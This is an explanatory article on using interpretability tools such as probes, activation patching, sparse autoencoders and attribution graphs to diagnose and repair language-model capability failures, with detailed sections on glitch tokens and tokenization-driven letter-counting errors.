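# Debugging language models from the inside: how interpretability is used to diagnose and repair capability failures

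## How a language model produces an answer, and what it means to debug one

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its rules aren't written by hand. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's predictions fit a very large body of text. Whatever procedures it learns for adding two numbers or recalling a capital city are stored in those weights, with no labels to identify them. When a model gets something wrong, its developers usually work from the outside, by rewording the prompt, adding training examples or training a bigger model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, work more like programmers debugging software. They record what happens inside the model while it processes a failing input, look for the point where the computation goes wrong, and try to repair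 it there.

### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a guide for newcomers, uses the example prompt "The capital city of France is".

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens (whole words, parts of words or a few characters) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives numbers instead of letters. Common English words usually have a token each, so this prompt is about six tokens long. Tokenizers can also represent text in odd ways. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose tokenizer handles capitals with a special caps-lock token, so when the model writes the acronym "DAG", it predicts the lowercase token "dag".

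Next the model looks up each number in a table and gets back an embedding, the list of numbers that training has assigned to that token. From here on there are six such lists, or vectors, one for each position in the prompt. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, and every layer adds to it twice:

h_new = h_old + a + f

Here *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *f* is that of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Because components only add to the stream, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, treats the final prediction as a sum of separate contributions. This matters for debugging because researchers can then ask how much each head or MLP contributed.

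Attention heads move information between positions. For the vector at "is", a head computes a match score against every position up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to add a weighted mix of information from those positions. One pair of weight matrices determines the scores, and another pair determines what information the head copies. A head that puts most of its weight on "France" can carry information about France to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

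An MLP works on one position at a time. Its first matrix compares the vector with thousands of stored patterns, a non-linear function keeps the strong matches, and a second matrix adds the information associated with them. Many researchers think of this as a lookup table for facts, partly because of a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues recount. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model correctly continued with "Seattle". The experimenters added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely, and then restored the original activations (the numbers the model computes along the way) one layer and one position at a time. The answer came back when they restored early MLP layers at the words "Space Needle" or late attention at the final word. If the France example works the same way, MLP layers at "France"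 retrieve something about Paris, and later attention heads copy it to "is".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix. This yields a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Ideally, "Paris" gets the highest probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

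### When the model cannot do its job

A capability failure is a case where the model cannot do what its developers built it to do. For example, it names the wrong city, miscounts the letters in a word, or drops a carry in a sum. Unwanted behaviour is something the model does, often competently, that its developers would rather it did not, such as writing abuse. Zhang and colleagues draw roughly this distinction when they sort applications of interpretability into those that improve alignment (safety, bias, persona) and those that improve capability (languages, factual knowledge, reasoning). The distinction is not clean, since they place work on "hallucination neurons" under alignment and the correction of stored facts under capability, though a user would see a false statement in either case.

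The distinction matters because the repairs differ. To stop a model from writing abuse, engineers can look for the components that drive it and switch them off, but switching off components seldom teaches a model to add. A model may give a wrong answer because information never reached the place where it was needed, because later layers didn't use information that did arrive, or because a stronger signal overrode the correct one. Switching off components can fix only the last of these problems. Zhang and colleagues describe an example in which some multilingual models slip into the wrong language because neurons specific to another language, such as German, fire during an English task. Silencing those neurons restores the English. Most of the work in diagnosing a capability failure is determining which of the three problems caused it.

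### Three steps, and a demanding version of the third

Researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim at. Neel Somani, who founded the blockchain company Eclipse Labs and earlier worked as a quantitative researcher at Citadel, has argued that the field should judge itself by "debuggability". NetNewsLedger's *Why Researchers Are Divided on Neel Somani’s Mechanistic Interpretability Framework* describes his argument. The article is promotional and, despite its title, quotes no researcher who disagrees with him, so it is better evidence of his views than of how others have received them. Still, his three stages are a useful way to organise the subject.

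The first stage is localization, which means finding the components responsible for the failure. Somani wants more than a correlation. An engineer should be able to search a stated range of inputs for counterexamples, where the failure occurs without the suspected mechanism or the mechanism is active without causing the failure. For a model that confuses capital cities, the range might be the two hundred or so prompts of the form "The capital city of X is". The second stage is intervention, which means changing the mechanism to remove the failure without doing damage elsewhere in the range. The last stage, which Somani calls certification, requires a claim that covers every input in the range, so a single counterexample would refute it.

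He wants to prove specific properties of a model, not that it will never err. He compares this to a web browser. Engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely, even though nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash. For language models he would use the same kind of tools, mainly SMT solvers, which are programs that determine whether any input could satisfy a set of logical conditions.

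How hard this is depends on the range of inputs. For two hundred capitals, one can run all two hundred prompts. For free text, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens, which is far too many to run. Somani regards the obstacle as one of engineering and scale, and he may be right, but the precedents he cites are small subcircuits, not whole models in ordinary use. Those who can't check the whole range can take a weaker third step, which is to test the repaired model on a sample of other inputs and count the new failures.

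### The tools

**Logit lens.** A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the last layer's vector. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if it had to answer at that point. For the France prompt, city names might appear in the middle layers and "Paris" might rank first later. If "Paris" ranked first at layer 20 but "Lyon" ranked first at layer 30, the layers in between would be the place to look for the error. The method assumes that earlier layers encode information the same way the last one does, which is often false near the start of the model. Rai and colleagues note that in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the top token in many early layers is just the input token. The lens also misses information that doesn't bear directly on the next token. A model asked to translate "nourriture"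 may well represent that the word is French, but a list of likely next tokens headed by "food" would not reveal it.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a city is a capital, from the model's activations. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each with the property, trains the classifier, and measures its accuracy at each layer. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that the model uses it. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make in this line of work. For example, a probe could probably recover from the vector at "France" that the country is in Europe, yet this may play no part in producing "Paris". A successful probe therefore rules out the diagnosis that the information never reached that vector, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a repair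 there would change the answer.

**Activation patching** is that experiment, and it uses two prompts that differ in one respect and three runs of the model. The clean run uses the France prompt and gives "Paris", and the corrupted run swaps in Italy and gives "Rome". The third run repeats the Italy prompt but replaces one activation, say a single head's output at "is", with its value from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. This tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also patch a value from the Italy run into the France run to test whether the model needs the component. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", because the gap stays the same if a component raises both equally.

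Patching establishes cause, but only for the chosen pair of prompts and the chosen measure, and it locates an important activation without showing what the activation contains. It can also mislead when researchers replace the activation with zeros or an average, because such a value may never have occurred in training. Rai and colleagues give the example of a component whose normal values lie on a circle, so their average lies at the centre, where no real value falls. If performance collapses, the unusual replacement value might be more responsible than the loss of the component. Testing every component separately is also slow, since each test requires another run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first and patch only the promising candidates.

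**Patchscopes** (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) insert a hidden vector from one prompt into a second prompt written to make the model spell out, in ordinary text, what the vector encodes. The second prompt might read "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the vector inserted at the question mark. Applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method first produced Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander, which suggests that the model settles gradually on what a name refers to. Only the vector carries over from the original prompt, but the layers after the insertion can supply facts of their own, so the text may contain more than the vector did, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. A poor second prompt can also fail to draw out what the vector encodes.

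**Sparse autoencoder (SAE).** A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, separately trained network that takes activations from one place in the model and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions, or features, drawn from a very long list, typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation vector. Training minimises

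(reconstruction error) + λ × (total feature activation)

where the second term pushes most features to zero on any given input and λ sets how hard it pushes. The result for a given token is a short list of active features with their strengths. People, or another language model, then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. (A variant, the crosscoder, learns one shared list of features for several layers at once, or for two models that researchers want to compare.) The names are interpretations and can be wrong. The reconstruction is imperfect too, and Rai and colleagues point to a subtler trouble: features that reconstruct activations well need not be the ones that matter for the model's behaviour.

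An **attribution graph**, the most ambitious of the tools, is a diagram of how features fed into one another to produce one output token from one prompt. To draw it, Ameisen and colleagues train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, built from features similar to those of an SAE. They then fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt, so that the effect of one feature on another is a simple number. Pruning removes roughly nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside a more direct shortcut. They tested the path in the model itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones, which changed the answer to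 Sacramento.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement, running by itself, matched the original's top token on only 50% of prompts in a set that excluded easy ones. For each prompt, the method adds correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these corrections. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Since May 2025, other researchers have been able to draw such graphs for popular open-weights models, using a library that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

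**Steering** changes the model's output while it runs. The researcher adds a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream:

h_new = h_old + α × v

Researchers commonly compute *v* by taking the average activation on prompts that show the desired behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that show the opposite. They can also use the direction of an SAE feature. Steering is easy to try and to undo because its effect ends when *v* is no longer added. A successful fix shows that adding *v* can change the output, but not that a deficit along *v* caused the original failure, since a large enough addition may work through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Researchers usually find the right α by trial and error, and if *v* mixes several concepts, steering affects all of them.

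### Counting what a repair fixes and what it breaks

No one seems to have counted how far along the three steps published work usually gets, but the literature gives some indication. Zhang and colleagues organise their field as a pipeline from locating to steering to improving the model, with no stage for certification, the third step. The closest thing they describe is a way of retraining a small part of the network with two goals, one that rewards the wanted change and another that penalises drift on a sample of other inputs. This is a sensible precaution, but it is far from a proof that the model's other behaviour is unchanged. Current work seems to commonly reach localization, often go on to an intervention, and handle certification, if at all, by testing on a sample.

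Such a test needs both the fix rate, which is the share of previously wrong answers that the repair makes right, and the break rate, which is the share of previously right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a repair has a fix rate of 40% and a break rate of 5%. The repair corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5% even though the fix rate is much higher than the break rate.

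Whether a repair improves accuracy also depends on how accurate the model was originally. At 90% accuracy, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the break rate must stay below a ninth of the fix rate, about 4.4% here, for the repair to help. With the same two rates, a model that gets only 500 of the 1,000 right would gain 200 correct answers and lose 25. A repair can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one even if its fix and break rates are the same for both. Net accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers the repair affected, since a change of half a point could mean that it did almost nothing or, as in the first example, that it flipped 85 answers.

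A break rate also covers only the correct answers that engineers test. If they repair a model's answers about capitals and then test only questions about capitals, the break rate will not reflect any damage to its arithmetic.

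## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model never learned properly

The easiest capability failures to trace happen at the start of the computation, when the model looks up a token's embedding and gets back numbers that training has hardly changed. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins described on the web forum LessWrong how some language models broke down over the string " SolidGoldMagikarp". The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, turns this string, including its leading space, into a single token. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model with the same vocabulary, produced "Distribute" when prompted to repeat the string. The model gave a sensible answer to a question about the game studio Nitrome when the prompt contained "The Nitrome". Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome",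 and the model wrote about curry.

Researchers call such vocabulary entries glitch tokens. The worst are usually undertrained, meaning they appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn what they stand for.

### How a vocabulary acquires entries the model rarely sees

Developers usually build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes or characters and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new vocabulary entry. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as GPT-2's 50,257. The developers then train the model, typically on far more text and sometimes on text of a different kind. A string that was common in the tokenizer's sample may hardly occur in the model's training text.

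In most models, a token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from the effect of weight decay, which pulls weights gently towards zero. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore stays near its random starting value or shrinks to almost nothing, so later layers receive a vector with almost no information about the text the token represents.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) report results for models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different data, which is close to a natural experiment. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is not on their list of failures for GPT-2, but GPT-J and Phi-2, two independent models that use GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data, both fail on it. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, and only 10 of its 993 most suspicious tokens turned out to be bad. OLMo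 v1.7 uses that tokenizer with different training data and has 178 bad tokens.

BPE also creates tokens that are rarely used, because it keeps the pieces of every merge. For example, "TheNitrome" is a fragment of "TheNitromeFan", and the tokenizer rarely produces it once the longer string has its own entry. A single document can also be enough to create an entry. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, was trained on public data, so Land and Bartolo could trace several Swiss German tokens to one source file containing a list of Wordle solutions.

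### Finding undertrained tokens from the weights

In the first of three steps, Land and Bartolo decode every vocabulary entry to text and tokenize that text again. If this doesn't return the original entry, ordinary text can never produce it, so they set it aside. They also set aside entries that contain only part of a character.

Next they rank the remaining entries by how undertrained they look, using the weights alone. The formula depends on whether the model has separate matrices for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the end. Most models do (their embeddings are "untied"), and for these the indicator is just the length of the token's input embedding:

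indicator(i) = ‖E_in[i]‖

A value near zero suggests that weight decay has been the main influence on the token. Models with "tied" embeddings, such as GPT-2 and Gemma, use one matrix for both jobs, and there the length is a poorer guide. Training adjusts every row of an output matrix at every step, lowering the scores of tokens that are not the right continuation. Tokens that are never right all get much the same push, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo estimate that direction by averaging the rows of tokens they know to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later:

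u = average of E_out[j] over the known unused tokens j

They then measure how far each token's row points away from it:

indicator(i) = 1 − (E_out[i] · u) / (‖E_out[i]‖ ‖u‖)

Again, a small value is suspicious. Someone has to pick the unused tokens by hand, so this version is not fully automatic.

In the third step, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by putting each into several prompts that almost always make a model repeat an ordinary token. They count a token as confirmed if the model assigns it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

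OLMo v1.7 has public training data, which allow a direct check of the method. The indicators tracked how often each token had appeared in training, from the rarest to the most common. Prompting the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 glitch tokens. Prompting it with only the top 2% of the ranking confirmed 175 (the paper's main results give 178), missing fewer than one in ten with 98% fewer prompts.

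| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
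| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary failed. The rate was much higher for Qwen1.5, probably because its developers adopted a large OpenAI vocabulary and extended it. More than four fifths of the Qwen tokens tested failed, which suggests that the 2% cut-off left many others uncounted. The vocabulary isn't the only factor, since Gemma 2B had about four times as many confirmed glitch tokens as Gemma 7B, which uses the same tokenizer.

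Only the developer can compute these indicators for a closed model. Land and Bartolo instead used open models with the same tokenizer to guess at candidates, and found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of similar behaviour in two newer models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Two ways to search without testing everything

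Li and colleagues needed about six hours per model to test a whole vocabulary. To reduce this time, they built GlitchHunter, which relies on their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters, and tests a small sample from each. It keeps only the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens, rebuilds the network from those, and repeats the process until no more tokens drop out.

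Across eight models, 99.44% of the tokens the method reported were glitch tokens, but it found only 63.20% of all glitch tokens. It can easily miss a glitch token surrounded by normal ones. A search took about 83 minutes on average, based on the times listed for each model, although the paper's text gives 72.

GlitchMiner, by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, starts from the model's behaviour. It asks the model to repeat a token *t* and measures how uncertain the model is about what to write, using the entropy of its predicted probabilities:

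H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is low if the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high if it spreads the probability widely. GlitchMiner computes the entropy at one token, together with its gradient, which shows how entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly. From these it estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest neighbours without running the model on each:

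H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + gradient · (e_t − e_t₀)

This estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the search stays local. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest true entropy, and repeats the process. An entry counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three differently worded prompts.

Across ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 612.0 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 tests, 10.5% more than the best earlier method found in the same number of tests. It found about 368 more in the next 1,000. Because GlitchMiner doesn't rely on glitch tokens forming clusters, it should transfer to new models more easily than GlitchHunter. It presumably does worse on tokens that a model misreads confidently, since a confident wrong answer has low entropy.

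### Why one paper counts 556 and another 22,026

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 bad tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues report 22,026 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model with a vocabulary of the same size. Both groups call these glitch tokens, but they test for them in very different ways.

Like Li and colleagues before them, Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat each token in its vocabulary, spell it out, and count its characters. A token that fails any of these tasks is classed as a glitch token, and this includes some ordinary words. GPT-3.5, for example, misspelt "hierarchy" as "hypherarchy", so Li and colleagues counted it as a glitch token. By their definition, glitch tokens make up over 2% of the text in three popular chat and instruction datasets. Tokens that common can't all be undertrained, and many of these failures probably reflect the general difficulty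 that models have in spelling words they otherwise know well.

The extra tasks explain only about a factor of two. Counting only failures to repeat lowers Tang and colleagues' Llama figure from 22,026 to 11,733, which is still 21 times Land and Bartolo's. Testing only the top 2% of candidates probably explains little of the remaining gap, since the full test added so little for OLMo. The definition of failure probably explains more. Land and Bartolo count a token as failing only if its probability stays below 1% under every prompt, while Tang and colleagues give the model one attempt and require an exact match. A model that gives the right token a 40% chance and a wrong one 45% would therefore fail Tang and colleagues' test but pass Land and Bartolo's.

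The number of glitch tokens found also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and recorded 6,425 failures. Li and colleagues tested the same model on all three tasks, but their figures imply only about 2,300 glitch tokens. Their prompts included worked examples and the opening words of the answer, whereas the GlitchProber prompt contained only the request. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 glitch tokens in the base version of the model.

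Glitch token counts from different papers are therefore not comparable. Fix rates are comparable only if the same people measured them on the same list of tokens, as Tang and colleagues did for four repairs on ten models.

### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber, the oldest of the four, works on activations. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared how Llama 2 processes glitch tokens and normal ones. Attention patterns and MLP values were much more scattered for the glitch tokens, and the differences were greatest in the later layers, roughly 19 to 31. Their tool learns the usual range of MLP activations from normal tokens. While the model runs, it adjusts a glitch token's values back towards that range if they fall outside it.

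Its developers report an average fix rate of 50.06% on five models, but Tang and colleagues got 24.63% on their ten. Their broader definition of glitch tokens doesn't explain the drop, because the rate is 22.9% if they count only failures to repeat. Different models and settings may explain it, and a rival team also has less reason to tune the method carefully. Modest results are also to be expected if the embedding never carried information about which letters were in the prompt, because moving later activations into a normal range can't supply it.

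GlitchEdit, an earlier method by Tang and several of the same colleagues, edits the glitch token's embedding directly. It blends the embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions, and keeps a blend only if the model then behaves better. This fixes 58.39% of the tokens and adds nothing to the running time. The blend is still an approximation, and in models with tied embeddings the edit also changes how the model scores that token as output.

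GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter, an extra set of weights attached to the MLP layers. A gate is meant to switch the adapter on only for the affected tokens. GlitchCleaner fixes 70.73% of glitch tokens, the best result of the three internal methods, but training takes more than ten hours per model on average.

| Method | What it changes | Mean fix rate | Normal tokens broken (of 1.58 million) | Preparation time | Added response time |
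|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds an adapter | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

All of these figures come from Tang and colleagues, who developed two of the four methods. They promise to release their code on publication, but for now the comparison relies on their own runs.

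### Changing the input instead

Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the BPE merge rule that creates a bad token, so that the tokenizer would instead produce the token's parts, which are often good tokens. This made matters worse for Llama-3.1-8B.

Of the model's 128,256 tokens, 22,026 (17.17%) fail at least one of the three tasks and 106,230 pass all three. Deleting the merge rules of the failing tokens fixes 36.82% of them (about 8,110) but breaks 9.73% of the passing tokens (about 10,336). The number of failing tokens rises by about 2,226, to 18.91% of the vocabulary. Because passing tokens outnumber failing ones 4.8 to 1, the deletion would have reduced failures at this fix rate only if it had broken less than about 7.6% of the passing tokens.

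The damage occurs because BPE builds longer tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, BPE forms the glitch token "rastructure" on the way to building "Infrastructure", which is a normal token. Without the rule for the fragment, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on it. Deleting more rules to break the bad tokens into smaller pieces always increased the damage and didn't reliably fix more.

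GlitchPatch avoids the problem by leaving the merge rules alone. The tokenizer runs as usual, so "Infrastructure" forms normally. A lookup table then replaces any glitch token in the result with other tokens that spell exactly the same bytes. The model itself is unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked about the glitch token "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts. It correctly describes an icon library if someone types "fort awesome", and with GlitchPatch it does so without the added space.

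Most of the work goes into choosing the replacement. For each glitch token, the program finds ways of covering its bytes with normal tokens, including tokens that BPE would never have used at that point. A cheap score picks up to eight candidates, and the program tries each of them on twelve test prompts. It then computes

U = (prompts fixed)/12 − 2 × (prompts broken)/(prompts passed before) − 0.02 × (extra tokens)/8

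and takes the candidate with the highest U, provided U is above 0.05 and the candidate passes three further tests. Breaking a prompt that used to work costs at least twice as much as fixing one gains. Before the replacement enters the table, it must also pass four more prompts that played no part in the choice.

On Llama-3.1-8B, GlitchPatch's search fixes 85.00% of glitch tokens, compared with 38.38% for simply splitting each one into its two BPE parts and leaving normal tokens alone. Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixes 85.10% on average, and the failing share of the vocabulary falls from 14.88% to 2.27%. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B cannot be fixed this way because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell.

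GlitchPatch's break rate is zero by construction, because its table contains only glitch tokens and a normal token tested by itself reaches the model unchanged. The internal methods also break very few tokens, at most 713 out of 1.58 million, so GlitchPatch's main advantages are that it fixes more glitch tokens and needs less computation. A more demanding test is whether the replacements harm the model's answers to longer prompts. On four standard benchmarks, 489 questions across the ten models contained a token that GlitchPatch replaced. Five of those answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

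Those benchmarks rarely depend on glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote tasks with glitch tokens in the prompt, in which five models answered questions about named things, copied sentences, and completed code. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for GlitchCleaner. This is better evidence of practical value than the fix rate, although about a third of the answers were still wrong.

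So the best repair doesn't require access to the model's activations or weights. Users only need to run the model and change the token IDs it receives, which suits companies that don't want to alter a model they have already tested. They do have to rebuild the table after every fine-tuning or change of tokenizer. Looking inside the model was more useful for diagnosis, because the embeddings show why these tokens fail and can be used to find the worst of them with little compute.

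### Building vocabularies with fewer bad tokens

Some developers made changes after hearing from Land and Bartolo. The Gemma team fixed HTML tags that were in the vocabulary but that the tokenizer could never produce. Land and Bartolo also investigated odd flag symbols in the vocabulary of Command R, a model from their own company, Cohere. They traced the symbols to a program that extracts text from Wikipedia and got a correction added to it. These mistakes in configuration and data handling are much easier to fix than a thousand undertrained embeddings in a finished model.

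For new models, they recommend training the tokenizer on text that resembles the model's training data, and preprocessing both sets of text the same way. They also recommend decoding and re-encoding the whole vocabulary before training starts, and checking for undertrained tokens after a small trial run, while the tokenizer is still easy to change.

Other researchers have changed BPE itself. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) describes two variants. PickyBPE discards merges that add little, and Scaffold-BPE removes rare tokens that serve mainly as steps towards longer ones. Either should reduce leftovers like "TheNitrome". *MUTANT*'s own recipe, for a tokenizer covering 22 Indian languages, sets the mix of languages in the tokenizer's training data to match the share of the vocabulary each script should get. Rana and colleagues also tried building a separate vocabulary for each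 script and joining them afterwards, but this split words into more pieces. The recipe is meant to represent text in fewer tokens, but Land and Bartolo's results would also support matching the data to the vocabulary.

Replacing a tokenizer removes the old glitch tokens but may introduce new ones. None of the problem strings that Land and Bartolo found for Claude 2.1 caused problems in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. GPT-4o has a new, larger vocabulary, in which they found undertrained tokens that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, still fails Tang and colleagues' repetition test on 6.8% of its vocabulary, compared with 9.6% for the much older Mistral-7B.

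## Spelling, counting and comparison errors that come from tokenization

Even a well-trained token doesn't directly show the model its letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "raw" and "berry", so the model looks up three embeddings and never receives "r" as a separate input. Asked how many times "r" occurs in the word, most models of 2024 answered two instead of three. Many models that miscount letters can still spell, so *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) goes too far in giving the usual explanation, that a model can't reason about the letters of a word if all it gets is a number. Models pick up spelling indirectly during training. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) points out, for example, that English adverbs tend to end in "y", so a word's grammar gives a clue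 to its letters.

### Where models keep their spelling

In *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), a small network learned to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. Results from probes like this can easily mislead. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, so a probe that has only learned to detect long tokens will appear to detect some spelling information. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) found this problem in earlier work.

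Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens of five letters or more. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of them perfectly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86%. Probes on the embeddings identified the first letter over 80% of the time in every model but Amber, and did steadily worse on later letters. Probes on later layers eventually became almost perfect, and in Llama their accuracy jumped suddenly a little under halfway through the layers. Part of that jump may only reflect the model's choice of its next token, because the probe for the third letter reads the position where the model is about to write that letter.

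Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, distinguished the information a model stores with a word from what it computes when asked about the word. They trained linear probes on the word's tokens in a statement ('The word "cat" appears in this sentence.') and on the last token of a question about the word. In all 16 models they tested, the word's tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters, beyond what simpler properties such as length would predict. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding.

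Asking the question added a signal in the later half of the network that was stronger in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, a probe for the last letter beat the simple predictors by 30.7 points at the word and by 25.7 points at the end of the question. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the margins were 34.4 points at the word and 43.4 points at the end of the question. So small and large models store similar amounts of information about a word's letters, but large models make more use of it when asked.

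### Missing letters, unused letters and failed counting

A model can miscount letters because it has no information about them, because that information doesn't reach the answer, or because it has the letters but adds them up wrongly. One way to test for the first cause is to supply the letters. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,001 letter-counting questions, first with the normal tokens and then with one token per character. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so supplying the letters removed only about a fifth of the errors. This may understate the effect, because text split this way is unfamiliar to the model and worsens its performance on most tasks.

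*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) also suggests that the difficulty is in the counting. Errors didn't depend much on how common a word or its tokens were, although models probably know the spelling of rare tokens less well. Errors increased most clearly with the number of letters that occur more than once in a word, and most models failed on words where a letter appears more than twice.

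In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that models have the right count but fail to use it. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 questions, with answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma ones mostly answered "1". Yet probes on the last token of the word recovered the count more than 80% of the time in most layers. Using the logit lens, they found that the last layers favoured the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads and MLP widened the wrong answer's lead over the right one by about 9 and 8 percentage points respectively.

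I'd expect some of this result to survive better controls, but not all of it.

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens only on questions the model got wrong. On those questions, the wrong answer must score higher than the right one by the final layer, so its lead must grow at some point even if the model never had the right count. Probes can also score well by relying on shortcuts such as word length. In Acharya and colleagues' first letter-counting test, word length alone predicted the answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common count, and their probes beat such shortcuts in only 2 of 16 models. After they chose words and letters to remove the shortcuts, the probes beat the remaining ones in 14 of 16 models. On this fairer test, the probes were only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers, a much smaller gap than Datta and colleagues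 report.

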